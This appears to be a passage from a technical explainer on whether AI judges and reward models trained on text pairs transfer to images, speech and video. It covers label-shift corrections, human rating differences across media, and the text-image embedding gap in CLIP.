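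A difference in averages has a similar effect. Suppose text vectors follow a normal distribution with variance 1 along some direction, and image vectors follow the same distribution shifted by m. The average squared weight is then e^(m²). Dividing the number of examples by this figure gives the *effective sample size*, which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise estimate. The table shows the effective sample size for 26 million text pairs, the number used to train Skywork-Reward-V2.

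| Shift m | Error of the best text-or-image classifier | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 9.6 million |
| 2 | 16% | 476,000 |
| 3 | 7% | 3,200 |
| 4 | 2% | 3 |

The combined size of shifts in independent directions is the square root of the sum of their squares. A shift of 0.4 in each of 100 such directions does as much damage as a single shift of 4, even though the media overlap heavily in each direction. The table's results are also optimistic because they assume that developers know the exact weights. Even with overlap, the right verdict can change if the encoder drops a decisive detail.

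Developers can reduce the variance by raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1, but this moves the result back towards the unweighted text average. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, avoid estimating the ratio. They choose the most even weights that make the source averages of chosen features match the target averages. No such weights exist if a feature is negative for every text example but positive on average for images, since a weighted average of negative numbers is always negative. Their method then gets as close to the target average as it can. Matching averages may also not be enough: values split evenly between −1 and 1 have the same average as values split evenly between −2 and 2. Amoukou and colleagues designed the method for tables of meaningful features, not images, and like any reweighting method it requires a small joint error λ.

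Reweighting can still be useful within the text data, for example to make a judge rely less on shortcuts in the wording, but it can't add visual evidence that the data never contained.

### Why randomly ordered pairs have no label shift

Under label shift, only the shares of good and bad outputs change, so p(x|y) cancels and the weight becomes p_T(y) / p_S(y).

For a pairwise judge, correcting for label shift changes nothing. Random ordering puts the better output first half the time in any medium, so both labels get a weight of 0.5/0.5 = 1.

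This follows from how developers arrange the pairs, so it holds only if they randomise the order in both media and leave out ties. If 5% of text pairs and 30% of image pairs are ties, the label shares have shifted. The symmetry also applies only to position, so people may still prefer model A's output to model B's 70% of the time. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that win rates reported by a judge have the same kind of bias as pass rates.

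The symmetry also affects a lower bound that Zhao and colleagues proved for judges that use a shared representation. Let L be the Jensen-Shannon distance between the label shares in the two domains, which runs from 0 to 1, and let R be the same distance between the representations. If L is at least as large as R, then:

e_S + e_T ≥ ½ (L − R)²

If half of the text outputs are good but only 5% of the videos are, L is about 0.453. If the representation removes every trace of the medium, R is 0, and the judge's two error rates must add up to at least 0.10. Simple counting gives a much higher minimum here. With identical representations, the judge passes the same share of items in both media. If it makes no mistakes on text, it passes half of the videos although only 5% are good, so it is wrong about at least 45% of them. Zhao and colleagues show that using separate encoders for the two domains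 doesn't avoid their bound.

They don't discuss preference pairs, but the formula applies to them easily. Random ordering makes the label shares equal in every medium, so L is 0. The condition then holds only if R is also 0, and the lower bound becomes 0. Making text and images indistinguishable therefore doesn't by itself cause a pairwise judge to make errors, but it doesn't ensure that the judge is accurate either. In the earlier example where perfect alignment reversed every target label, the labels were evenly split in both domains, so the lower bound was 0 even though the errors added up to 1.

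In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) bound the difference between source and target error by two terms, one depending on the change in label shares and the other on the change in the judge's error rates for each correct label. When pairs are randomly ordered, both labels are equally common in each medium, so the first term is 0 and any extra errors must come from the change in error rates. For example, if the judge errs on 10% of text pairs and 25% of image pairs, whether the better output comes first or second, that change accounts for the whole 15-point loss. Measuring it requires labelled image pairs.

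### Why pass/fail verdicts are more fragile

Random ordering doesn't protect a judge that rates single outputs. Suppose a judge passes 90% of successful attempts at a task and 10% of failed ones. The table shows the results per 1,000 attempts when the success rate falls but the judge's error rates stay the same.

| | 50% of attempts succeed | 5% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts that the judge passes | 450 | 45 |
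| Failed attempts that the judge passes | 50 | 95 |
| Pass rate | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Precision (share of passed attempts that succeeded) | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Accuracy is the same in both columns, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss that most of the passes are now wrong. This matters most for difficult tasks, where agents rarely succeed.

Scores that developers read as probabilities need the same correction. In the first column, a pass means odds of 9 to 1 that the attempt succeeded. When the ratio of successes to failures drops from 1:1 to 1:19, those odds become 9 to 19, a probability of 0.32. To be 90% sure that an attempt succeeded, a developer would need a score that meant 99.4% under the old success rate. The ranking of attempts doesn't change, because the correction multiplies the odds for every attempt by the same factor.

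### Estimating the success rate from the verdicts

If the success rate on video is unknown, *black-box shift estimation* can recover it without labels. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, introduced the method, which needs only the judge's error rates on labelled source data and its verdicts on unlabelled target data. With a success rate of s, the judge above has a pass rate of:

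0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8s

An observed pass rate of 0.14 gives s = 0.04/0.8, or 5%. If half of the text examples were successes, the developer can retrain the judge, weighting successes by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and failures by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. With more than two labels, the same calculation uses the full table of how often the judge gives each verdict for each correct label.

The method works even with a biased or poorly calibrated judge, provided that:

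- items with a given label look the same in source and target,
- every label in the target also occurs in the source, and
- the judge's verdicts distinguish between the labels.

Lipton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and small photographs. They created the shifts themselves by resampling the classes, which guaranteed the first condition. The experiments are good evidence that the method works under label shift, but they don't show how often real shifts are of this kind.

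Suppose the judge's false positive rate on video is 30%, because it overlooks physical failures that a written report would have stated. The true success rate is still 5%, so the pass rate is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.33. The method returns (0.33 − 0.1)/0.8, or about 29%, which is almost six times the true rate. The developer would also calculate a precision of 0.78, when it is actually 0.14. The developer could not detect the problem from the pass rate alone, because a judge with the text error rates would produce the same pass rate if 29% of attempts had succeeded. Apart from sampling error, only a pass rate below 0.1 or above 0.9 would show that the error rates had changed.

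Lipton and colleagues suggest checking for label shift by testing whether the reweighted source items resemble the target items. Raw text and raw video would fail this check immediately. In a shared representation, the check can pass when it shouldn't, as in the example with reversed labels, where the weights are all 1 and the two domains match perfectly.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues propose a weaker condition, *generalized label shift*, which requires only that items with the same label look alike in the representation. This is more plausible across media, since a written success and a filmed one could have similar vectors. If the condition holds, the sum of the judge's source and target error rates is at most twice its source error rate on whichever label it gets wrong more often. But without target labels, developers can confirm the condition only under further assumptions, such as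 that good and bad outputs occupy separate regions of the representation and that these regions are the same in both media.

### Error rates can change even within text

Recent work applies the same correction to language models that grade answers, usually under the name *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, after a 1978 method for medical screening tests. In the notation of this example, the formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) is:

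success rate = (pass rate − false positive rate) / J

J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show that this estimate stays unbiased when the share of correct answers differs between the labelled and unlabelled data, unlike several common alternatives. They assume that the judge's error rates don't change, because developers use the same judge and prompt for both sets. In a test on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of chatbot answers, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models. But the labelled and unlabelled sets were random splits of the same text data, so the test couldn't measure what happens when error rates differ. In a move to video, the error rates can change even if the judge and prompt stay the same, because the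 verdict now also depends on what the encoder captures.

If the false positive rate in the new medium is δ higher than assumed, the estimated success rate is too high by (1 − s) × δ / J. In the video example, that is 0.95 × 0.2 / 0.8, or about 24 percentage points. With a J of 0.4, the error would be twice as large.

Fiedler found that a judge's error rates can differ greatly without any change of medium. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and Mistral Large judged the answers. J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but when Fiedler used one shared set of error rates for both models, the corrected estimate put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. When the error rates were measured separately for each model, the interval included the true difference but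 ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. A different correction that used labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. If changing only the model that writes the answers can have this effect, it is risky to assume that error rates measured on text also apply to video.

The correction is also useless if the judge never reports a problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this case for a judge of deployed agents that handle transactions. If the judge raises no false alarms, the formula turns an observed defect rate of zero into an estimate of zero, however many defects the judge misses.

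### What newer methods still assume

Three other recent papers make label shift methods more precise or more widely applicable. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2025) extends efficient estimation to continuous labels, which could include ratings on a fine scale. *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (2026) adapts conformal prediction, which gives a range of answers designed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, and treats the size of the shift as known. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) gives another way to estimate the new label shares. All three require items with the same label to look the same in source and target.

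The main assumptions behind these methods fare differently when a judge moves from text to video:

| Assumption | After a move from text to video |
|---|---|
| Items with the same label look alike | Fails for raw inputs. It may hold in a shared representation, but unlabelled data generally can't confirm it. |
| Every target label occurs in the source | Usually holds for pass and fail. It fails if the video rubric adds a category such as "flickers". |
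| The verdicts distinguish the labels | Developers can check this on text, but it may fail on video. |
| The judge's error rates stay the same | Often doubtful, because the judge now depends on visual evidence. |

*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) studies a broader kind of shift that combines covariate and label shift. The paper still treats the target as a reweighted version of the source, so the two must overlap.

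Without such assumptions, developers need target labels, as the earlier impossibility theorems imply. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that the number of labels needed to learn how a model scores each class in the target grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error requires about four times as many labels.

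The amount of labelling needed can be moderate when both outcomes are common. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate that, for a judge that passes 90% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones, about 200 labelled examples, half good and half bad, can narrow the 95% interval to less than 10 percentage points when the pass rate is 0.3. But if only 5% of attempts succeed, finding 100 successes by random sampling means labelling about 2,000 videos.

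## Do people judge the same content alike in different media?

People sometimes judge the same content differently depending on whether they read, hear or watch it. In a controlled comparison of text and speech, readers and listeners preferred the same chatbot answer on only 53 of 100 prompts. Much of that disagreement is noise, since two groups of readers also often disagree. But some of it comes from the medium, and on those items a judge that gives the same verdict in both media is wrong in one of them.

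### Readers and listeners

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 prompts, each with two chatbot answers, from PRISM, a collection of real conversations between people and language models. A speech synthesiser read all 200 answers aloud in one neutral voice. The researchers randomly assigned people in the US to read or listen to the answers, and 94 of them (48 readers and 46 listeners) passed an attention check. Participants saw the earlier conversation as text, read or heard the two answers in turn, and rated each from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number. They then chose the better answer or declared a tie. Each answer received about nine ratings in each medium.

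| | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two ratings when a rater picked a winner | 41.7 | 27.9 |
| Effect of an answer's length on its rating (regression coefficient) | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Reliability of one rater | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Reliability of the whole panel's average | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Time per pair | 79 seconds | 136 seconds |

Reliability here is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between answers rather than from raters or chance. Listeners picked winners on smaller rating differences than readers did, but reliability didn't differ significantly between the two media, so listeners weren't simply more careless. If a developer turned ratings into preference labels using a cut-off set on text, such as counting any gap below 30 points as a tie, the developer would lose more than half of the listeners' choices, because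 their median gap was 20.

Readers and listeners disagreed most over a request for "an interesting fact about fishes". Answer A gave three facts with some elaboration, and answer B gave one. Readers scored A at 82 and B at 48, and one complained that B had only one fact. Listeners scored A at 58 and B at 91, and one said that A "went off course".

Two other cases had different causes. In one, an answer to a request for a six-month wrestling storyline told a better story but broke off partway, with the champion crowned after three months. Readers marked it down, while listeners preferred it. In the other, an answer ended with invented dialogue. Readers skipped the dialogue and rated the two answers about equally, but listeners had to hear it and scored that answer 41 points lower. These are the three most extreme cases of 100, so they don't show how often verdicts change.

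Listeners still rated longer answers higher on average, but by a smaller margin than readers did. Broukhim and colleagues also discuss a 2024 study by Cho and colleagues, which found that people penalise wordiness more in speech than in text. But that study's best speech-adapted model wrote longer answers than the baseline model, and people preferred them. A developer therefore can't adapt a text-trained judge to speech just by making it favour shorter answers.

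The results for speech also varied with the voice. On 30 of the prompts, the researchers repeated the test with three other voices. With the most expressive one, the average gap between ratings was about 61% of the way from the original voice's figure to the readers' figure. That voice also spoke faster, so expressiveness may not fully explain the change.

### How much of the disagreement is noise?

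The 53% agreement rate between media is close to chance, but people agree only slightly more often within a single medium. On a different selection of 30 prompts, Broukhim and colleagues repeatedly split each panel into random halves. The two halves agreed on the winner 54% of the time among readers and 56% among listeners. Full panels would probably agree with each other somewhat more often, because they average over more raters.

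These figures are low despite a reliability of 0.74 or more, probably because the reliability figure covers all 200 answers. It rises when raters agree that the answers to one prompt are better than the answers to another, but picking a winner depends only on the difference between two answers to the same prompt, which is often small.

The individual ratings give better evidence of a real effect. The medium didn't shift preferences in any general direction, but a statistical model that let its effect vary from prompt to prompt fitted the data significantly better (p < 0.001). These effects had a standard deviation of about 13 points on the gap between the two ratings. The winner also changed on 68% of the 40 prompts that made sense only in light of the previous turn, compared with 35% of the others. Noise alone would change the winner at most half the time on average, so the 68% points to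 a real effect, although with so few prompts some of the excess could be luck.

### What a change in the right verdict costs a judge

As in the earlier case of an encoder that hides the medium, a judge that ignores the medium is wrong about one version of every matched item on which the right verdict changes. If δ is the share of such items, the judge's source and target errors satisfy:

e_S + e_T ≥ δ

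If δ is 0.15, a judge that makes no mistakes on text is wrong on at least 15% of the spoken versions, and a judge that is wrong on 5% of the text versions is wrong on at least 10% of the spoken versions.

Real judges will usually have a higher error rate than this minimum. Suppose a text-trained judge always matches readers' preferences on the 15% of items where readers and listeners differ, and errs on 4% of the rest. Its error is 0.85 × 0.04 = 3.4% on text and 3.4% + 15% = 18.4% on speech. Further training on readers' preferences could remove only 3.4 points of the speech error.

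A judge can avoid the bound by taking the medium into account, but readers' preferences alone aren't enough to identify which verdicts it should change. Suppose a judge matches readers perfectly and is wrong on 15% of its speech verdicts. Reversing a random 15% of all its speech verdicts would raise that error to 25.5%, because most of the reversed verdicts would have been correct.

Estimating δ means separating it from noise. Let D be the share of items on which a panel of readers and a panel of listeners pick different winners, and let W be the share on which two panels in the same medium do. If the noise is equally strong on all items, then:

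δ = (D − W) / (1 − 2W)

With large panels, D might be 0.22 and W 0.10, which gives a δ of 0.12/0.80 = 0.15. In the speech study, D was 0.47 and the split halves suggest a W of about 0.45, which gives a δ of 0.02/0.10 = 0.20. But with 100 prompts, D has a standard error of 0.05. Raising D by that much gives a δ of 0.70, and lowering it by that much gives a negative δ. So the study shows that the medium affects some preferences, but it is too imprecise to show how often the medium changes the winner. More raters per answer would lower W, which would make the estimate much less sensitive to errors in D.

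### Different raters in the same medium

Changing the raters can matter as much as changing the medium. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared a judge's scores for 1,600 news summaries with human ratings. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, following the same instructions. Across these four qualities, the judge's scores correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

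One crowdworker's ratings correlated about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's scores did, so the poor predictions weren't due to a weak judge either. Across judges from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd never exceeded about 0.05.

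The two panels seem to have rated different things. The experts' scores depended partly on which system wrote the summary, while the crowd's depended partly on which article was summarised and hardly at all on the system. This is a reason to use experts when comparing summarization systems, but Narayanan doesn't establish that either panel is right. Expertise may not explain the whole difference, because the procedures also differed. The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second.

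A developer could easily mistake a difference between panels of labellers for an effect of the medium. If experts labelled the text pairs and crowdworkers labelled the images, a judge's measured accuracy could drop sharply even if nobody's verdict depended on the medium. Broukhim and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning people from one pool to each medium. A developer who reports a judge's accuracy has to name the panel as well as the medium.

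### Written and virtual moral dilemmas

Psychologists have found larger differences between media in moral dilemmas, but their experiments changed more than the medium. In *Affective basis of judgment-behavior discrepancy in virtual experiences of moral dilemmas*, Patil, Cogoni and colleagues (2014) gave 40 people the same four dilemmas as text and as interactive scenes on a screen, on average 102 days apart. In one dilemma, participants could divert a train so that it killed one person instead of several. The researchers expected fewer people to sacrifice the one person in the interactive scenes, because the scenes would be more upsetting, but more people did. The difference was larger for people who had read the text first.

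*Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) used the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five people is to push a large man into the path of a trolley. Of the 20 people who faced the dilemma through a virtual reality headset, 70% pushed him. Of the 20 who read about it, 20% said that pushing him was acceptable and 10% said that they would do it.

*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers on the subject. The table gives the share of participants who sacrificed one person, or approved of doing so, in some of the studies it covers.

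| Study | Participants | Text | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patil and colleagues, train and similar dilemmas | 40 | 76% | 95% |
| Francis and colleagues, first footbridge study | 40 | 20% | 70% |
| Francis and colleagues, second footbridge study | 62 | 10% | 63% |
| Later footbridge study with a modified scene | 82 | 18% | 53% |
| Footbridge study of moral reasons | 107 | 31% | 43% |
| Later study of the trolley dilemma | 60 | 77% | 82% |

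The direction is the same in every row, but the size varies widely, and the last two differences could easily be due to chance in samples of that size. The large footbridge effect has held up in repeated tests, but it is less clear that the medium causes it, because the task and the information changed too. People wearing the headset had to act within ten seconds, after a voice had told them that pushing the man could save the others, while people who read the dilemma answered questions about it.

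Two driving experiments in the review separated these factors better by showing participants the same traffic dilemmas in different ways. Participants made largely the same choices about whom to save whether the scene was abstract or lifelike, and whether it appeared on a desktop screen or in a headset.

The medium may also change people's reasons. In *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality*, Terbeck, Charlesford and colleagues (2021) asked 107 people to explain their choices. According to the review, those who read the dilemma referred more to the consequences for themselves, while those who experienced it in virtual reality referred more to the other people involved. *Goodness behind a wheel* (2026) points out that answers to written sacrificial dilemmas are especially sensitive to wording, so text isn't a neutral baseline either.

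### Slow motion and judged intent

Slowing down a video is a much smaller change, since viewers see the same events from the same angle. Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016), in *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent*, showed people surveillance footage of a real murder or a violent tackle in American football. Across four experiments with 1,610 participants, those who watched in slow motion tended to see the act as more intentional, partly because they felt the person had had more time to act. In four more experiments with 2,737 participants, showing people both speeds reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

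Chicago Booth's *Viewing video in slow motion makes action appear more intentional*, a press release from Caruso's university, reports that slow motion nearly quadrupled the number of simulated juries that would vote unanimously for first-degree murder. The effect on each juror could be much smaller. If 12 jurors vote independently, a 12% relative increase in each one's chance of voting for that verdict makes a unanimous vote about 3.9 times as likely.

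Later studies give mixed results. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (Spitz and colleagues, 2018) found that football referees chose more severe penalties after watching in slow motion. But *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* (Mather and Breivik, 2020) found no significant difference in how often 80 elite English officials judged 60 incidents deliberate (53.8% in slow motion and 56.3% at normal speed). Slow motion did make them stricter about incidents that had earned a red card and more lenient about those that had earned a yellow card. Every clip lasted six seconds, so the normal-speed versions also showed more of the build-up.

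In *Speed and contextual information of a crime-related video bias the responsibility judgments*, Ribatti, Lanciano and colleagues (2024) showed 300 people a video of an assault at one of five speeds and found that speed had no overall effect on how intentional they judged the assault to be. Their slowest version ran at 88% of normal speed, whereas the football officials' slow-motion clips ran at 25%. There is evidence that slow motion affects how ordinary viewers judge some clips, but not that it does so in general.

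### Bias to correct or preference to respect?

A developer could object that some of these differences are mistakes that a judge shouldn't copy. The wrestling story was incomplete whether people read it or heard it, and listeners may have found that harder to notice. In the fish example, though, listeners' preference for the shorter answer reflects a real feature of the medium, because they can't skim past the two unrequested facts. Both cases count as changed winners in the agreement figure.

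How a developer classifies these cases changes δ. Suppose listeners' verdicts differ from readers' on 15% of items, but the listeners are mistaken on a third of those. The right verdict then changes on only 10% of items. A judge that always gives the readers' verdict would have a true error of 10% on speech, but a measured error of 15% against the listeners' labels. Readers can also be mistaken. If they overrate long answers, a text-trained judge learns to do the same, and testing it against other readers' verdicts won't reveal the problem. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that labels from listeners might help correct this, but they haven't tested the idea.

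Some experiments could help tell mistakes from preferences:

- Researchers could point out what people missed and ask again. If listeners change their minds on learning that the wrestling story stops early, their first verdict was a mistake. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret, because a bias can survive correction. In the slow-motion experiments, viewers who knew how much time had really passed still saw more intent.
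- They could remove the suspected cause but keep the medium. If listeners with a skip button no longer mind the extra fish facts, the cost of listening explains their preference. That preference would still be valid for a product without a skip button.
- They could show the same people both versions and ask which verdict they stand by for the intended use. The speech study can't answer this because separate groups read and listened.
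- They could measure results, such as how much listeners remember from each answer or whether they get what they asked for.

The question also affects which verdict a judge should match. For a voice assistant, the natural standard is what well-informed listeners prefer, even where readers would disagree. Whether a footballer meant to hurt an opponent is a question of fact, so the right answer doesn't depend on playback speed.

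## When are text and image representations close enough for a judge to transfer?

Even when people judge a description and a picture alike, a model's ability to match their judgments on both depends on how its internal vectors for the two are related. A pairwise judge can tolerate a large offset between text and image vectors if the offset is about the same for every item. It has more trouble with an offset that varies with the content, and it can't recover a detail that the encoder has dropped.

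### How images and words become vectors

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network for images and another for text. Each turns its input into a vector of length 1. *Contrastive training* on captioned pictures makes each picture's vector more similar to its own caption's vector than to the other captions' vectors. To classify a photograph, a developer compares its vector with the vectors for phrases such as "a photo of a cat". *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) explains that the text vectors then work as linear classifiers on image vectors. Many chatbots that accept pictures combine an image encoder like CLIP's with the projector and language model described earlier.

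A photograph and its caption end up some distance apart in the embedding space. The *embedding gap*, which many papers call the modality gap, is the average offset between matched images and texts. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, measured it in 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, using CLIP and a similar model called SigLIP. A single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. An item's position along that direction was enough to tell images from texts without error.

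Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, explain why training leaves a gap between picture and caption vectors. Contrastive training only requires each picture to be closer to its own caption than to the others, so it can succeed while all the pictures stay far from all the captions. Before training, the two encoders' vectors form two tight, separate clusters. Early training shrinks each cluster along the line between them. Later training matches pictures to captions in the other directions without changing the distance between the clusters. Chowers and colleagues prove this under certain conditions, and their simulations show the same pattern.

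### Why a classifier can ignore the gap

Suppose the captions for a cat and a dog have the vectors (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the matching photographs have the vectors (−1, 3) and (1, 3). The second number distinguishes captions from photographs. But a classifier that outputs "dog" when the first number is positive and "cat" when it is negative labels all four correctly.

Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, turned this idea into a theorem with three conditions:

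- The offset between an image vector x and its caption's vector y is the same vector g for every pair, so x = y + g.
- The offset is at right angles to all the directions in which images differ from one another.
- Apart from their component along g, the image vectors average to zero.

Under these conditions, a linear classifier trained on images gives exactly the same outputs on the captions, provided that training minimises squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The proof goes as follows, with W standing for the classifier's weights:

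1. All training images have the same component along g, so any weight on g adds the same constant to every image's output.
2. The targets and the rest of the output both average to zero, so adding a constant can't reduce the squared error.
3. The penalty makes any weight on g costly, so the best classifier has Wg = 0.
4. Therefore Wx = Wy + Wg = Wy.

The same argument applies to a classifier trained on captions and used on images. This case also shows that transfer can occur even when the bound is vacuous, because this kind of training never produces a classifier that relies on the gap between text and image representations.

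Zhang and colleagues checked the conditions on CLIP, using MS-COCO, a set of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. The gap was at right angles to the variation among the vectors, as required. It was also nearly constant across classes of objects, with an average cosine of 0.94 between a class's offset and the overall average. For individual pairs, the cosine was only 0.70. The offsets for pairs had an average length of 1.18, so the part common to all pairs was about 0.83 long and the part that varied was about 0.84. A constant gap therefore describes classes well, but it is much less accurate for the individual outputs that a judge compares.

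The table shows how well classifiers trained on text did on images. The MS-COCO task was to identify which of 80 kinds of object a photograph contained. It was scored by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed objects and false alarms. The ImageNet task was to pick one of 1,000 categories, scored by accuracy. "Gap closed" means the researchers subtracted each medium's average vector from the vectors of its items.

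| Task and classifier | Text-trained, on text | Text-trained, on images | Text-trained, on images, gap closed | Image-trained, on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, linear | 66.3 | 48.3 | 47.7 | 67.9 |
| MS-COCO, small neural network | 68.3 | 59.3 | 61.7 | 71.6 |
| ImageNet, linear | 99.7 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 70.9 |
| ImageNet, small neural network | 99.5 | 45.5 | 44.4 | 66.9 |

The classifiers trained on text scored well above baseline on images, where an untrained classifier scored about 4 on MS-COCO and guessing would score 0.1 on ImageNet. But they scored 9 to 54 points lower on images than on text, and closing the gap changed the results by less than 3 points, so the constant offset explains little of this loss. The offset mattered more for transfer from images to text, where closing the gap raised the linear classifier's MS-COCO score on captions from 54.3 to 61.7. Zhang and colleagues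 attribute the large ImageNet loss, from near-perfect accuracy on text, to the lack of variety in the training texts, which were 80 templates filled in with category names.

### Is a smaller gap better?

Later work supports this geometry, but the results of closing the gap are mixed. Chowers and colleagues found that moving one medium's vectors towards the other's made many models less sensitive to small disturbances without reducing accuracy. But *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) reports that closing CLIP's gap on a set of small photographs distorted the geometry and made classification much less accurate.

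Part of the disagreement comes from different ways of closing the gap. Classification accuracy fell by 2.1 points when Sharma and Saxena subtracted the average offset along the main direction from the image vectors, but rose by 2.5 points when they subtracted each medium's full average instead. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) gives a more general reason for caution. Classification depends on how an image's scores for the different classes rank, and that ranking can get worse while the average gap shrinks.

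Subtracting averages can still be useful. *TextME* (2026) describes a method that trains a network on centred text vectors and then applies it to centred vectors from other media. The method needs only unpaired samples to estimate the averages.

### Why a constant offset cancels in pairwise comparison

A pairwise judge can manage with weaker conditions than Zhang and colleagues' theorem requires. The derivation below is not from their paper, but it starts from the same setup. Suppose a reward model gives a vector z the score r(z) = w·z + b. If an output has the vector t as a description and v = t + g as a picture, then:

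r(v) = r(t) + w·g

r(v_A) − r(v_B) = r(t_A) − r(t_B)

The offset g adds the same amount, w·g, to every image's score. This amount cancels in a comparison between two images, whatever the size or direction of g, so pairwise verdicts don't change and g needn't be orthogonal to anything. But it can change which images clear a fixed pass mark.

w·g cancels only if both outputs are in the same medium. If A is a picture and B is a text, w·g stays in the comparison and favours the same medium every time. Sharma and Saxena saw this effect in search. When images and texts were ranked together, the gap sorted them by medium. Subtracting each medium's average raised a ranking score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

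Image understanding is harder than comparing two pictures, because both answers are about the same photograph. If the judge scored the photograph and the answer separately and added the results, the photograph would add the same amount to both totals and couldn't affect which answer wins. The judge has to combine the two, for example by taking the dot product p·a of the photograph's vector p and the answer's vector a. Replacing a description with a photograph then changes the comparison between answers a and b by g·(a − b). This is zero only if the gap g is at right angles to a − b, so the theorem's second condition matters again. In Sharma and Saxena's classification test, which also compared one image with several texts, subtracting the constant offset changed 27% of the predictions. About 8% of all predictions went from right to wrong and 6% from wrong to right.

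An offset that varies with content can reverse verdicts even between two pictures. Let v = t + g + e, where e depends on the item. Then:

r(v_A) − r(v_B) = r(t_A) − r(t_B) + w·(e_A − e_B)

Suppose A's description outscores B's by 1.5 points. If B's picture is vividly coloured and the colour adds 1.8 points to its score, B wins by 0.3. Smaller leads are easier to reverse. Suppose w·e varies randomly and independently between items, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. It then reverses about 2% of verdicts with a lead of 1.5 points and 24% of those with a lead of 0.5. A systematic effect such as colour is worse than random variation, because an image generator trained on the judge's scores can learn to exploit it.

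The derivation applies to the layer from which the model computes its score. Most judges have many nonlinear layers before that point, and these can turn a constant offset at the input into one that varies with content.

### Do text and images share the same structure?

If image and text representations differed only by an offset or a rotation, images with similar representations would have captions with similar representations. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, found that they often do not. Two street scenes in MS-COCO had a similarity of 0.96 as images but 0.44 as captions, because one caption mentioned red double-decker buses and the other a building with a spire. Two photographs of small birds on branches had nearly identical captions but a similarity of −0.06 as images. Across the dataset, the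 similarity scores of a vision model and a text model differed about three times as much as those of two text models.

Gideoni and colleagues argue that larger models won't remove this mismatch, because it comes from the data. The word "green" in a picture's caption doesn't specify the shade, and no projector can recover the shade from the caption.

They also connected a language model to an image encoder trained only on image categories, and left a few concepts, such as pizza, out of the paired images and texts used to link the two. The language model and the encoder had each already learned these concepts. The combined 7-billion-parameter model named them in 21.5% of test pictures, compared with 87.3% when the paired data included them. It described one pizza as a large, round pie with a crust. Similarly, a judge might learn from text that people dislike a certain defect and still fail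 to apply this to pictures if its paired data never linked the defect's name to its appearance.

Other results are more encouraging. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) studied the internal direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce a given word. They fitted one rotation on 1,446 words to map these directions from a text-only language model into the image vectors of a vision-language model, and it also worked for words left out of the fit. When they added the mapped difference between "elephant" and "dog" to the image vectors for a photograph of a dog, the model answered "elephant". Similar rotations worked between language models and image classifiers that had never been trained on text.

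These findings are compatible. Gideoni and colleagues rule out an exact linear match for everything images and texts contain, but accept that partial alignment is likely. Murphy and Brostow show an approximate match good enough to control which object a model names. A judge needs a good match only in the directions that affect its verdicts, and how good that match is depends on the quality being judged.

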